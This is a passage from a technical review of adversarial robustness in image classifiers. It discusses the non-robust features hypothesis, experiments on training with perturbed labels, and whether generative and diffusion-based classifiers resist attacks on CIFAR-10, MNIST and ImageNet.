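Adding synthetic images clearly helps, but this doesn't confirm the sample-size explanation, because the diffusion model that produced them was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs. Generating images and training a classifier on them is therefore still a way of learning from those photographs, and the synthetic images can't add information about the true classes that the photographs didn't contain.

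So $R_n$ for the original training set is at most about 29%, again assuming that the attacks missed few errors. Plain adversarial training had a robust error of 45%, and at least 16 points of that came from the network and its training. The data were sufficient for a much more robust classifier than plain adversarial training produced. Richardson and Weiss had found something similar on their modelled faces, where a million examples did little to make an ordinarily trained network robust.

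Further gains also take much more data. For the same Wide ResNet, 20 times as many synthetic images (and three times as many training epochs) cut the robust error from 36.0% to 32.7%, a relative reduction of 9%. If every further 20-fold increase gave the same relative reduction, a robust accuracy of 90% would take roughly $10^{16}$ times as many images. This extrapolation rests on only two points, and larger networks help too, but even the RobustBench leader, with 300 million synthetic images, is still far from 90%. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, the robust error falls sharply once the sample is a few times larger than the threshold. More data may not even narrow the gap between robust and ordinary accuracy, and *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that it can widen it.

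It isn't clear why synthetic images help so much. Bartoldson and colleagues, among others, attribute the benefit largely to image quality. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the most important factor, and mention earlier evidence that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones.

Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier using the internal description of an image that a diffusion model's middle layers compute while it removes noise. A small additional network translated the classifier's own description of an attacked image, and they trained the classifier so that the result resembled the diffusion model's description of the clean image with a little noise added. This raised the vision transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and its ordinary accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. Robust accuracy rose more without synthetic images, from 55.27% to 57.71% on the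 Wide ResNet.

The benefit seems to depend on learning to generate images. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images instead, and used its descriptions in the same way. With a million synthetic images, robust accuracy was 62.62% using the classifier's descriptions, 64.09% using the diffusion model's, and 63.35% using neither.

On ImageNet at 4/255, adding 4 million synthetic images raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from 49.40% to 54.34%, and the diffusion descriptions raised it to 56.42%. (*VanillaBench* reports 62.12% for a different robust model.) These ImageNet classifiers started from networks pretrained on other images, so the argument about $R_n$ doesn't apply to them.

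At larger budgets, networks have high robust error even on the images they train on. Dai and colleagues adversarially trained a large Wide ResNet on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships. At an ℓ2 budget where the lowest possible error was near 0, its robust error on those images was never much below 60%. Random guessing would give 67%. A shortage of examples can't cause these errors, because they occur on the training images. Larger networks helped slightly at small budgets but not at large ones.

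Part of this failure may arise because training minimises cross-entropy, a smooth measure of how little probability the network gives to the correct label, rather than the number of errors. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) computed the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack for two-class tasks. Adversarially trained networks came fairly close to this minimum but remained much further from the lowest possible number of errors.

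## Whether networks rely on real but fragile features of the data

CIFAR-10's training images contain enough information to train a far more robust classifier than ordinary training produces. Ordinary training may miss it because the images also contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse, and the training objective doesn't discourage using them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial perturbations work by altering such patterns. If so, a fooled network is responding to real evidence about the class that people don't see.

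### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \geq \rho.$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

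$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

In an earlier example, the means of two Gaussian classes differ by 6 along a first coordinate with standard deviation 1, and by 0.1 along a second with standard deviation 0.01. The first coordinate has a usefulness of 0.95 and the second 0.98. A perturbation of 0.1 lowers the usefulness of the first to 0.92 and of the second to −0.98. Ordinary training favours the second coordinate because it only rewards usefulness on unperturbed inputs.

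If photographs contain real but fragile features, those features would explain several earlier findings. Attacks would transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task learn the same fragile features. Adversarial training would reduce accuracy on ordinary images because it discards patterns that predict the label. It would also need more images, since each image has less usable information left.

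The definition alone is too loose to establish any of this. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the whole data distribution, such as one that reverses its sign on every image outside that distribution. Every distribution therefore has useful, non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits some artificial constructions, but argue that these wouldn't produce their experimental results.

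### Training without the fragile features

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They used an adversarially trained network, which classifies images using the features in its last layer before the output. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random, changed its pixels until its values in that layer matched those of $x$, and gave it the label of $x$. Any feature that this network ignores should keep its value from the random image and so no longer predict the label.

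They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a conventionally trained network as the starting point:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
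| Ordinary training, robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, conventional network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images gave ordinary training some robustness, though far less than adversarial training gives. Part of the shortfall arises because the network was trained on changed images but tested on ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 62% on unseen images made by the same procedure as the training images, and 48% on ordinary images.

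*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports rebuilding the dataset and using AutoAttack to test networks trained on it. Robust accuracy was about 19% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original result, and at best about 12% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effects of the data from those of training, because the cleaned images depend on what an adversarially trained network had already learned to use.

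### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment tests whether the perturbations contain information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training image, with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class. They then labelled the image with that class, so a person would see a dog labelled "frog" and think the label was a mistake. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

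They chose the wrong class either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network classified untouched photographs much better than guessing, which would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs and helps to identify them. If they only exploited quirks of the attacked network, learning to associate those quirks with labels wouldn't have helped the new network classify untouched photographs.

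The random labels allow another explanation. A perturbation towards "frog" may add a faint trace of robust frog features, and the new network could learn from this trace because the visible content no longer predicts the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

The shifted labels are stronger evidence because the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that relied on visible content would label a dog "frog". The new network gave the shifted answer on 16.2% of test photographs and the correct answer on 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network gave the shifted answer on 65.5% and the correct answer on 5.8%. Small perturbations barely change a robust network's features, so the new network had little to learn from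 except the visible content.

### Errors that carry no features

Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples contain nothing of this kind. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the one he was attacking. At each step of the attack, he pushed the image towards the wrong class for the target network and towards the right class for the other ten. This removes whatever the networks have in common. He then compared the results with those of a standard attack, in how often they fooled a freshly trained network into the same wrong class, and in what a network learned from them under shifted labels:

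| Perturbations | Fool a new network | Correct answers after training on them | Shifted answers after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations still fooled the target network about 99% of the time. They are simply errors of that one network, and they exist within the same size limits as standard adversarial perturbations.

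Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, on a scale from −1 to 1, with pixel noise of up to 0.1 and 10% of labels flipped. A linear rule can tell the two colours apart under changes of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the flipped ones. A perturbation of only 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the noise in the labels.

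Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, repairing the errors of individual networks won't remove the problem. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. Both points seem right, but their claim that networks trained on shifted labels learn mostly from the fragile features is less well supported. It holds for their own experiment and for Nakkiran's standard ℓ2 attack, but with his standard ℓ∞ attack the new network gave the shifted answer more often than the correct one.

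*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this division and calls examples that exploit the blind spots of one set of weights "adversarial bugs". If a network used no fragile features, its remaining vulnerability would depend on how common these bugs are, and Nakkiran describes them as abundant.

### Features of the data or of the first network

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that wrong labels can teach a network even without perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained on the clothing with these labels then recognised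 91% of real handwritten digits.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which a new network partly recovers an old one from its outputs. Ilyas and colleagues responded that their experiments work even when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights and must be learning the same features, as they had claimed. They also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's perturbed images match the first network's outputs just as well, yet a new network learns nothing useful from those images.

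Theory has since clarified what passes between the networks. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed small networks trained on images that are nearly orthogonal to each other, and Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the result to any data distribution, provided the network has two layers and is wide enough. For two classes, and a simple loss, a perturbation of image $x$ towards class 1 points approximately along

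$$\sum_k y_k\, \Phi(x, x_k)\, x_k,$$

where the sum runs over the training images and Φ is a positive weight that is larger for images similar to $x$. The perturbation thus adds a faint blend of the images in class 1 and subtracts a blend of those in the other class. It looks like noise, but it can contain information about the entire training set. A new network trained on many such perturbations learns to respond to the same blend.

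The visible content of the images interferes with learning from the perturbations, but its influence largely averages out if the target labels are random. In the analysis of nearly orthogonal images, the perturbations' influence on a typical test image exceeds that of the visible content by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of training images. The new network can even learn when its training images are only random noise with perturbations added.

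These theorems support the mechanism but weaken the inference from it. They show that the new network will agree with the old one whatever the distribution, even if the old one learned nothing true or fragile. In one test, the two classes were Gaussians in 100 dimensions, each centred 3 units from the best boundary, and the perturbations had length 0.01. The pattern that separates these classes is extremely robust to perturbations this small, yet a new network could still learn it from the perturbations alone. Success with perturbations is therefore not enough to show that the features are non-robust. The evidence for that comes from the shifted labels, where robust features would have led to the wrong answer. The theorems also concern shallow networks, and Kumano and colleagues note that deep ones probably use higher-level features that their analysis doesn't cover.

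### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a simple case exactly. Two Gaussian classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance $\Sigma$. The classifier estimates these parameters by maximum likelihood and labels a point $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Because of the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$, it measures distance in standard deviations, so a small step in a direction where the data barely vary counts as a large one. The attacker's perturbation is limited in ordinary Euclidean length, and non-robust features arise from the mismatch between these two measures of distance.

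To quantify this, they let the attacker make an input as improbable as possible under its own class, at a price $C$ for the size of the perturbation. If the variances in the different directions are $s_1, \dots, s_d$, the loss rises in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \left[\left(\frac{C s_i}{C s_i - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right],$$

as long as $C$ exceeds $1/s_i$ for every direction. For a given total variance, the sum is smallest when all variances are equal. With $C = 10$ and two variances of 1, it is 0.47. With variances of 1.8 and 0.2, it is 3.12, nearly all of it from the narrow direction.

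The formula does not contain the means, however, so it describes how easily an attacker can lower the density of an input, much like the Gaussian result of Pope and colleagues. It doesn't show that anyone can change the classifier's answer. If the classes differ only in the wide direction, the classifier gives the narrow one no weight, and the same large loss comes with a perfectly safe boundary. A narrow direction becomes a non-robust feature only if the class means also differ along it. (This mismatch exists within each class, unlike the unequal variances between classes that made the optimal classifier fragile earlier.)

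For the robust version of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues found that training against the attacker leaves the mean unchanged but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda \Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where λ falls as the budget grows. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the ordinary classifier gives the narrow coordinate 167 times the weight of the wide one. With λ = 10, the fitted variance of the wide coordinate only rises from 1 to 1.19, but that of the narrow one rises a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.103. The wide coordinate then gets five times the weight of the narrow one, and the distance from each class mean to the boundary grows from 0.068 to 2.96. Adversarial training acts here as an instruction to distrust directions that the attacker can easily change.

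In this example, ignoring the narrow coordinate lowers accuracy somewhat, but Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists and standard training still produces a fragile one. The existence of non-robust features therefore doesn't imply a high $R^*$, the lowest robust error of any classifier. The training objective can just as well turn a harmless property of the data into a weakness. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a result of this type for images made of sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones. Standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, and adversarial training strengthens the robust ones.

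Results on Gaussian data may not carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on some Gaussian tasks, a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker can reach perfect accuracy on unperturbed data, even when almost all of its training data are in effect mislabelled. Nothing similar happens with the photographs in CIFAR-10.

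### Useful for what?

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything except supervised classification. They built robust and non-robust datasets by the procedure of the first experiment and trained networks on them with objectives that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two altered versions of the same picture similar descriptions. They also used diffusion models and networks that fill in hidden parts of a picture. Afterwards they trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal description and measured its accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with natural images. These are results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

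| Training objective | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest figure across all the objectives was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks of the same design trained on different objectives. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in the training images to trigger a particular answer.

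The comparison with a planted pattern goes too far, because such a pattern doesn't occur in ordinary photographs, and the networks trained on wrong labels classified ordinary photographs correctly. The low scores also have a simpler explanation. An image in the non-robust dataset mostly looks like the random image it started from, and only a faint pattern matches its label. A network that learns without labels will mainly encode what is visible, which is useless for predicting that label. Ilyas and colleagues only claimed that the faint pattern correlates with the class, and Li and colleagues' results are compatible with that. The results do challenge the idea that any good learner will find these features, since the poor transfer between objectives suggests that whether a network uses them depends heavily on how it learns.

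Recent papers mostly assume that non-robust features exist and ask where they matter. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical scans, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop such features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for harm from these features without an attacker, and identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones. Any two classifiers that make different errors will have such images, so finding them doesn't by itself show that fragile features caused the errors.

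### Testing the odds with a density model

All of these experiments use a second network to judge whether a perturbation contains real evidence. Class densities would allow a direct test. Before the perturbation, the odds of the target class $t$ against the original class $y$ are $p(x|t)\,p(t)$ to $p(x|y)\,p(y)$. The perturbation changes the logarithm of these odds by

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p(x'|t)}{p(x'|y)} - \log\frac{p(x|t)}{p(x|y)}.$$

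Δ doesn't depend on the priors or the choice of pixel coordinates, because their effects cancel. If the perturbation alters a real feature, Δ should be clearly larger than for random perturbations of the same size. If it only exploits an error in the network, the network's estimate of the odds will rise but the true odds won't.

Both outcomes are easy to find in artificial data. In the Gaussian example with the narrow coordinate, the odds that an input at the centre of one class belongs to that class are about $3 \times 10^{29}$ to 1. Moving the input by 0.1 along the narrow coordinate changes the odds to about $8 \times 10^{13}$ to 1 in favour of the other class, so the perturbed input does belong to the other class under that distribution. In Nakkiran's task, the odds that a white image has its usual label are 9 to 1. They remain exactly 9 to 1 after a perturbation of 0.01 that keeps the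 pixels within the normal range of noise, but the trained network changes its prediction.

Richardson and Weiss's experiment on modelled faces is the closest thing to this test on realistic images. They didn't report how much the perturbations changed the true odds, but their measurements put a limit on the change. In the symmetric smiling dataset, the perturbations that fooled the convolutional network were on average about 27% as long as those that reversed the true odds. The log-odds in that model fall roughly in proportion to the distance moved towards the other class, so even a perturbation aimed straight at the other class would have removed only about 27% of the evidence for the right answer. The network's errors on these faces therefore can't be correct readings of the distribution, though the perturbations may still have contained a little real evidence.

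There seems to be no published test of this kind on natural photographs, although the literature is large enough that one could have been missed. Song and colleagues measured how a perturbation changes the density of an image as a whole. This doesn't answer the question, because an attack can lower that density while shifting the odds between the classes in either direction.

The test would be hard to do convincingly. Non-robust features probably consist of fine detail, so a model that blurs the images, as the mixtures of factor analyzers do, might show no change in the odds only because it never represented the relevant pattern. A flow captures more detail, but it is itself a deep network, and Pope and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image can greatly change a flow's likelihoods. A rise in the odds under a flow might therefore mean only that the flow had been fooled in the same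 way as the classifier.

It would help to make the perturbations against the classifier only, so that they don't target the density model's own errors, and to fit several kinds of density model on separate halves of the data to see whether they agree. But perturbed photographs mostly lie where natural ones are extremely rare. The odds between the two classes there depend on how their densities fall off away from the data, and a finite set of photographs provides very little evidence about that.

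## Classifying images with the density model itself

A model that can compute the odds between classes is already a classifier. Given a density for each class, Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x|y')\,p(y')}.$$

A generative classifier fits a density $p(x|y)$ to each class and picks the class for which $p(x|y)$ times the class prior $p(y)$ is highest. Ordinary networks are discriminative classifiers, which learn $p(y|x)$ directly and don't estimate how probable an image is.

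*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) explains why generative classifiers might be robust. An image's density under a class roughly measures how close the image lies to that class. An attacked photograph of a cat should still be far from the dog images, so its density under "dog" should be low unless the picture has become ambiguous. If ordinary networks fail only because they ignore density, a classifier built from good densities should resist attack.

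This argument has a gap, because the denominator in Bayes' rule, the overall density $p(x)$, is the same for every class and so can't affect which class is most probable. A perfect discriminative classifier and a perfect generative one therefore give identical answers. Density could still help if the classifier abstains when $p(x)$ is unusually low. Fitting whole images might also produce better class probabilities where training examples are scarce.

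The result of such a test is also hard to interpret. A generative classifier may fail because its densities fit badly or because of the data, since even the exact classifier was fragile on Richardson and Weiss's asymmetric face data. If it withstands attack, the reason may be good densities, averaging or randomness in the computation, or a weak attack.

### Digits

Li and colleagues built their classifiers from variational autoencoders (VAEs), which give only a lower bound on the likelihood. To tighten the bound, they drew ten sets of hidden values per class and averaged over them. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the best of four generative designs kept 81.5% accuracy, and the other three kept 29% to 33%. Two discriminative models with the same kind of hidden values kept 20% and 30%.

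In the best model, the class could influence the image only through the hidden values, which form a bottleneck. A discriminative model with a similar bottleneck withstood two of the three ℓ∞ attacks better than any generative model. So some of the robustness probably comes from the bottleneck rather than from modelling the density.

Li and colleagues also used the densities to detect and reject suspicious images, with thresholds that rejected 5% of clean ones. The detectors caught most of the heavily altered digits. But the attacks targeted only the classifier, so these rates don't measure how well the detectors would work against an attacker who also tried to evade them.

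Around the same time, Schott, Rauber and colleagues used VAEs to build an MNIST classifier that also relied on a likelihood bound and set a record for robustness. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues write in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that this classifier was very slow and had been shown to work only on MNIST, but that it proved a generative classifier can be very robust in practice.

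### A nearly perfect model that is easy to fool

Fetaya and colleagues asked whether a good enough density model must be robust, and constructed a case where it isn't. Let $U(a,b)$ be the distribution that spreads probability evenly over all points whose distance from the origin is between $a$ and $b$. Two equally common classes have the true densities

$$p(x|0) = \lambda_1 U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_1)\,U(1,1+\Delta),$$
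$$p(x|1) = \lambda_2 U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_2)\,U(2,3).$$

Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and nearly all of class 1 lies much further out. A few inputs from each class lie inside the ball. The model has the exact density for class 1, but for class 0 it uses $U(0,1+\Delta)$, which covers the ball and the shell evenly.

In high dimensions this is almost the same distribution, because the ball holds hardly any of the volume. With 3,072 dimensions, $\Delta = 0.01$, $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-6}$, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is about 0.0015 bits per input. Published CIFAR-10 models often differ from one another by hundreds of bits per image.

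Inside the ball, however, the true odds are 100 to 1 in favour of class 0, while the model's odds are about 19 million to 1 in favour of class 1. An attacker can move almost any class 0 input into the ball with a step of at most 0.01, so about half of all inputs are vulnerable. This step raises the input's density under the model, so a detector that looks for low density won't flag it. Fetaya and colleagues proved that such cases exist for any positive divergence and any perturbation size, if the dimension is high enough.

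This example from Fetaya and colleagues improves on the two concentric spheres because the density under the fitted model doesn't fall and reveal the attack. With the spheres, an attacker can cause errors without changing the true density, but they point out that the fitted model's density might still fall.

The vulnerability in this case comes from the model rather than the data, since the Bayes-optimal classifier assigns class 0 to both the ball and the shell and so withstands the attack. But the likelihood barely reflects the flaw, and a test set of 10,000 inputs would contain, on average, only 0.5 class 0 inputs from the ball. A detector that also rejected unusually high densities could catch the attack, because only about one natural input in 20,000 lies in the ball.

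### What a label is worth in bits

Fetaya and colleagues also trained generative classifiers on real images, using a version of Glow with one Gaussian per class in its latent space. When trained only to maximize likelihood, it classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images. PixelCNN++, a successor of PixelCNN, reached 25.5% on CIFAR-10.

The training objective explains these low figures. The average cost of an image and its label splits into two parts:

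$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y|x)].$$

At 3.53 bits per dimension, encoding a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,800 bits. Without any information about the label, a model can assign each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, which uses $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. Perfect classification would therefore save at most 3.3 bits, or 0.03% of the total. A tiny improvement in predicting background texture saves more. A model that gives the right class a probability of one in a million uses about 20 bits for the label. Under this objective, a model that can't classify reliably therefore scores better if it keeps the class probabilities close together.

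Adding a separate penalty for classification errors raised Glow's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.2%. Reserving a few latent dimensions for the class raised it to 84.0%, while the likelihood worsened from 3.47 to 3.53 bits per dimension. That increase is about 184 bits per image, or 55 times the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes. With a similar penalty, PixelCNN++'s accuracy rose to 85.8% and its likelihood worsened from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension.

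The same arithmetic makes wrong labels hard to detect. The model assigns a class 99.999% probability when the image's density under that class is about a million times its density under each other class, a difference of only 20 bits. Densities vary far more than this from one image to the next, so pairing a photograph with the wrong label doesn't make its density unusual.

I think the small margin also helps explain the fragility. In Pope and colleagues' experiments, changes of two brightness steps worsened Glow's average score by over 30,000 bits per image. If the shift differed between classes by even a thousandth of that amount, the predicted class could change.

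### The same attacks on digits and photographs

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the versions of Glow with the classification penalty. One attack used the model's gradient and the other needed no gradient, and they adapted both to evade a detector that rejects images with low likelihood. The budgets were Euclidean lengths of 1.5 for digits and 0.13 for CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

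| Attack | MNIST: fooled classifier | MNIST: also undetected | CIFAR-10: fooled classifier | CIFAR-10: also undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gradient | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Without gradient | 82% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| With gradient, adapted | 100% | 17% | 99% | 6% |
| Without gradient, adapted | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the adapted gradient-free attack succeeded every time, even though the detector was strict enough to reject a fifth of the genuine test images. Someone who had tried only the gradient attacks would have concluded that the detector worked well.

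The MNIST model that Fetaya and colleagues describe as robust is only partly so, and only with the detector. Three of the four attacks fooled the classifier itself on most digits, and the unadapted attack without gradients went undetected on 43% of digits. The adapted version did worse because it had to avoid low-density images along the way, but an attacker can use whichever version works better.

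They blended pairs of images from different classes to explain the difference between the datasets. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped between the two digits, as it should for an image that is neither. On CIFAR-10, the blends had a higher average likelihood than the real photographs, and the detector accepted all of them. A blend has less contrast than its originals, so this may be another case of the likelihood paradox, in which density models assign higher likelihood to plain images.

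They also pasted MNIST digits onto backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The digits were as easy to classify as before, with 98% accuracy, but the images were much harder to model, at 4.58 bits per dimension instead of 1.10. Blends had high likelihoods, as on CIFAR-10. The problem therefore comes from the amount of detail unrelated to the class, not from the difficulty of the classification task. However, this experiment tested only blends, not attacks.

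### Better likelihoods without robustness

In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) tested whether a better density model could solve these problems. They used a diffusion model that takes the class as an extra input, and computed its likelihoods with the probability flow equation, a method that is exact up to numerical error. The model scored 3.11 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and classified 95.04% of the test images correctly, almost as many as a comparable discriminative network (95.42%). One model can therefore have both good likelihoods and good accuracy, contrary to what the earlier models had suggested.

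The classifier's robust accuracy was 0% at both an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The attack was properly adapted to the defence, because it followed the gradient of the likelihood computation itself. The attack was so slow that Zimmermann and colleagues tested only 216 images.

They also repeated the blending test and found that the model now assigned lower likelihoods to blends than to real photographs. Its fragility therefore can't be due to assigning blends too high a likelihood. It also can't be due to ignoring the label, because the model classifies images accurately.

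Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the success on MNIST depended on Euclidean distance. A VAE with Gaussian pixel noise scores an image for each class largely by its distance from the nearest image the model can generate for that class. A small perturbation barely changes these distances, so it can't change the answer if the classes are far enough apart, as with the flat sheets of Richardson and Weiss. This works for digits, but the pixel distance between photographs is a poor guide to their content. Having few hidden values may also help, but a diffusion model has as many as the image has pixel values.

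Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, scaled exact-likelihood classifiers up to full-size ImageNet photographs. They trained a normalizing flow and varied how much weight the training gave to classification:

| Training | Bits per dimension | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 2.59 | not a classifier |
| Low weight on classification | 4.34 | 67.30% |
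| High weight on classification | 22.68 | 76.18% |
| Classification only | 47.01 | 76.27% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | none | 77.40% |

Even the low weight worsened the score by 1.75 bits per dimension, or over 260,000 bits for a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. Mackowiak and colleagues found that the immunity to attack reported for simpler datasets did not hold on ImageNet, although the densities helped detect attacked images.

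*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses a visual autoregressive model, which converts an image into 680 discrete codes, called tokens, and predicts them from coarse to fine. The model gives an exact likelihood for the tokens but no density for the pixels. On 100 ImageNet classes, the basic classifier had 83.30% accuracy and an improved version had 89.32%, compared with 91.90% for ResNet-50.

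Chen, Inouye and Gao tested the model on five sets of unusual but unattacked images, but they don't report its accuracy under small adversarial perturbations. It beat ResNet-50 on only one set, photographs that are especially hard for ordinary networks, where it scored 10.0% and ResNet-50 scored 2.0%. Another test does show some sign of fragility. Adding slight noise to the internal description from which the tokens come changed 69% of the tokens, even though the reconstructed picture looked the same.

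Their results also support the argument about label bits. As they enlarged the model, its generated images became more realistic, but its accuracy fell from 83.30% to 64.96%. The larger models predicted the remaining tokens well even when given the wrong class, so the class made less difference to the likelihood.

### Diffusion classifiers

The strongest results for generative classifiers come from diffusion models that don't compute an exact likelihood. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, added noise ε to an image at many noise levels $t$ and had the model predict the noise, once for each possible class. The average error gives a bound on the log-likelihood:

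$$\log p(x|y) \geq -\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon\|^2\big] + C.$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. The classifier picks the class with the smallest error.

In another version, they first changed each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps to raise the image's overall likelihood bound, much as PixelDefend does with PixelCNN. They also tried this preprocessing in front of an ordinary network. These are the CIFAR-10 results, on 512 test images except for the score-based classifier:

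| Classifier | Likelihood | Ordinary accuracy | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | differential equation | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Joint energy model | unnormalized | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Diffusion classifier | bound | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Preprocessing and ordinary network | bound, for preprocessing only | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Preprocessing and diffusion classifier | bound | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
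| Adversarially trained network (ℓ∞) | none | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

The combined system scored 75.67%, slightly above the RobustBench leader's 73.71%. This isn't a clear lead, because the standard error with only 512 images is about 2 percentage points. A network adversarially trained for ℓ2 attacks beat the combined system at ℓ2 0.5, with 84.77%.

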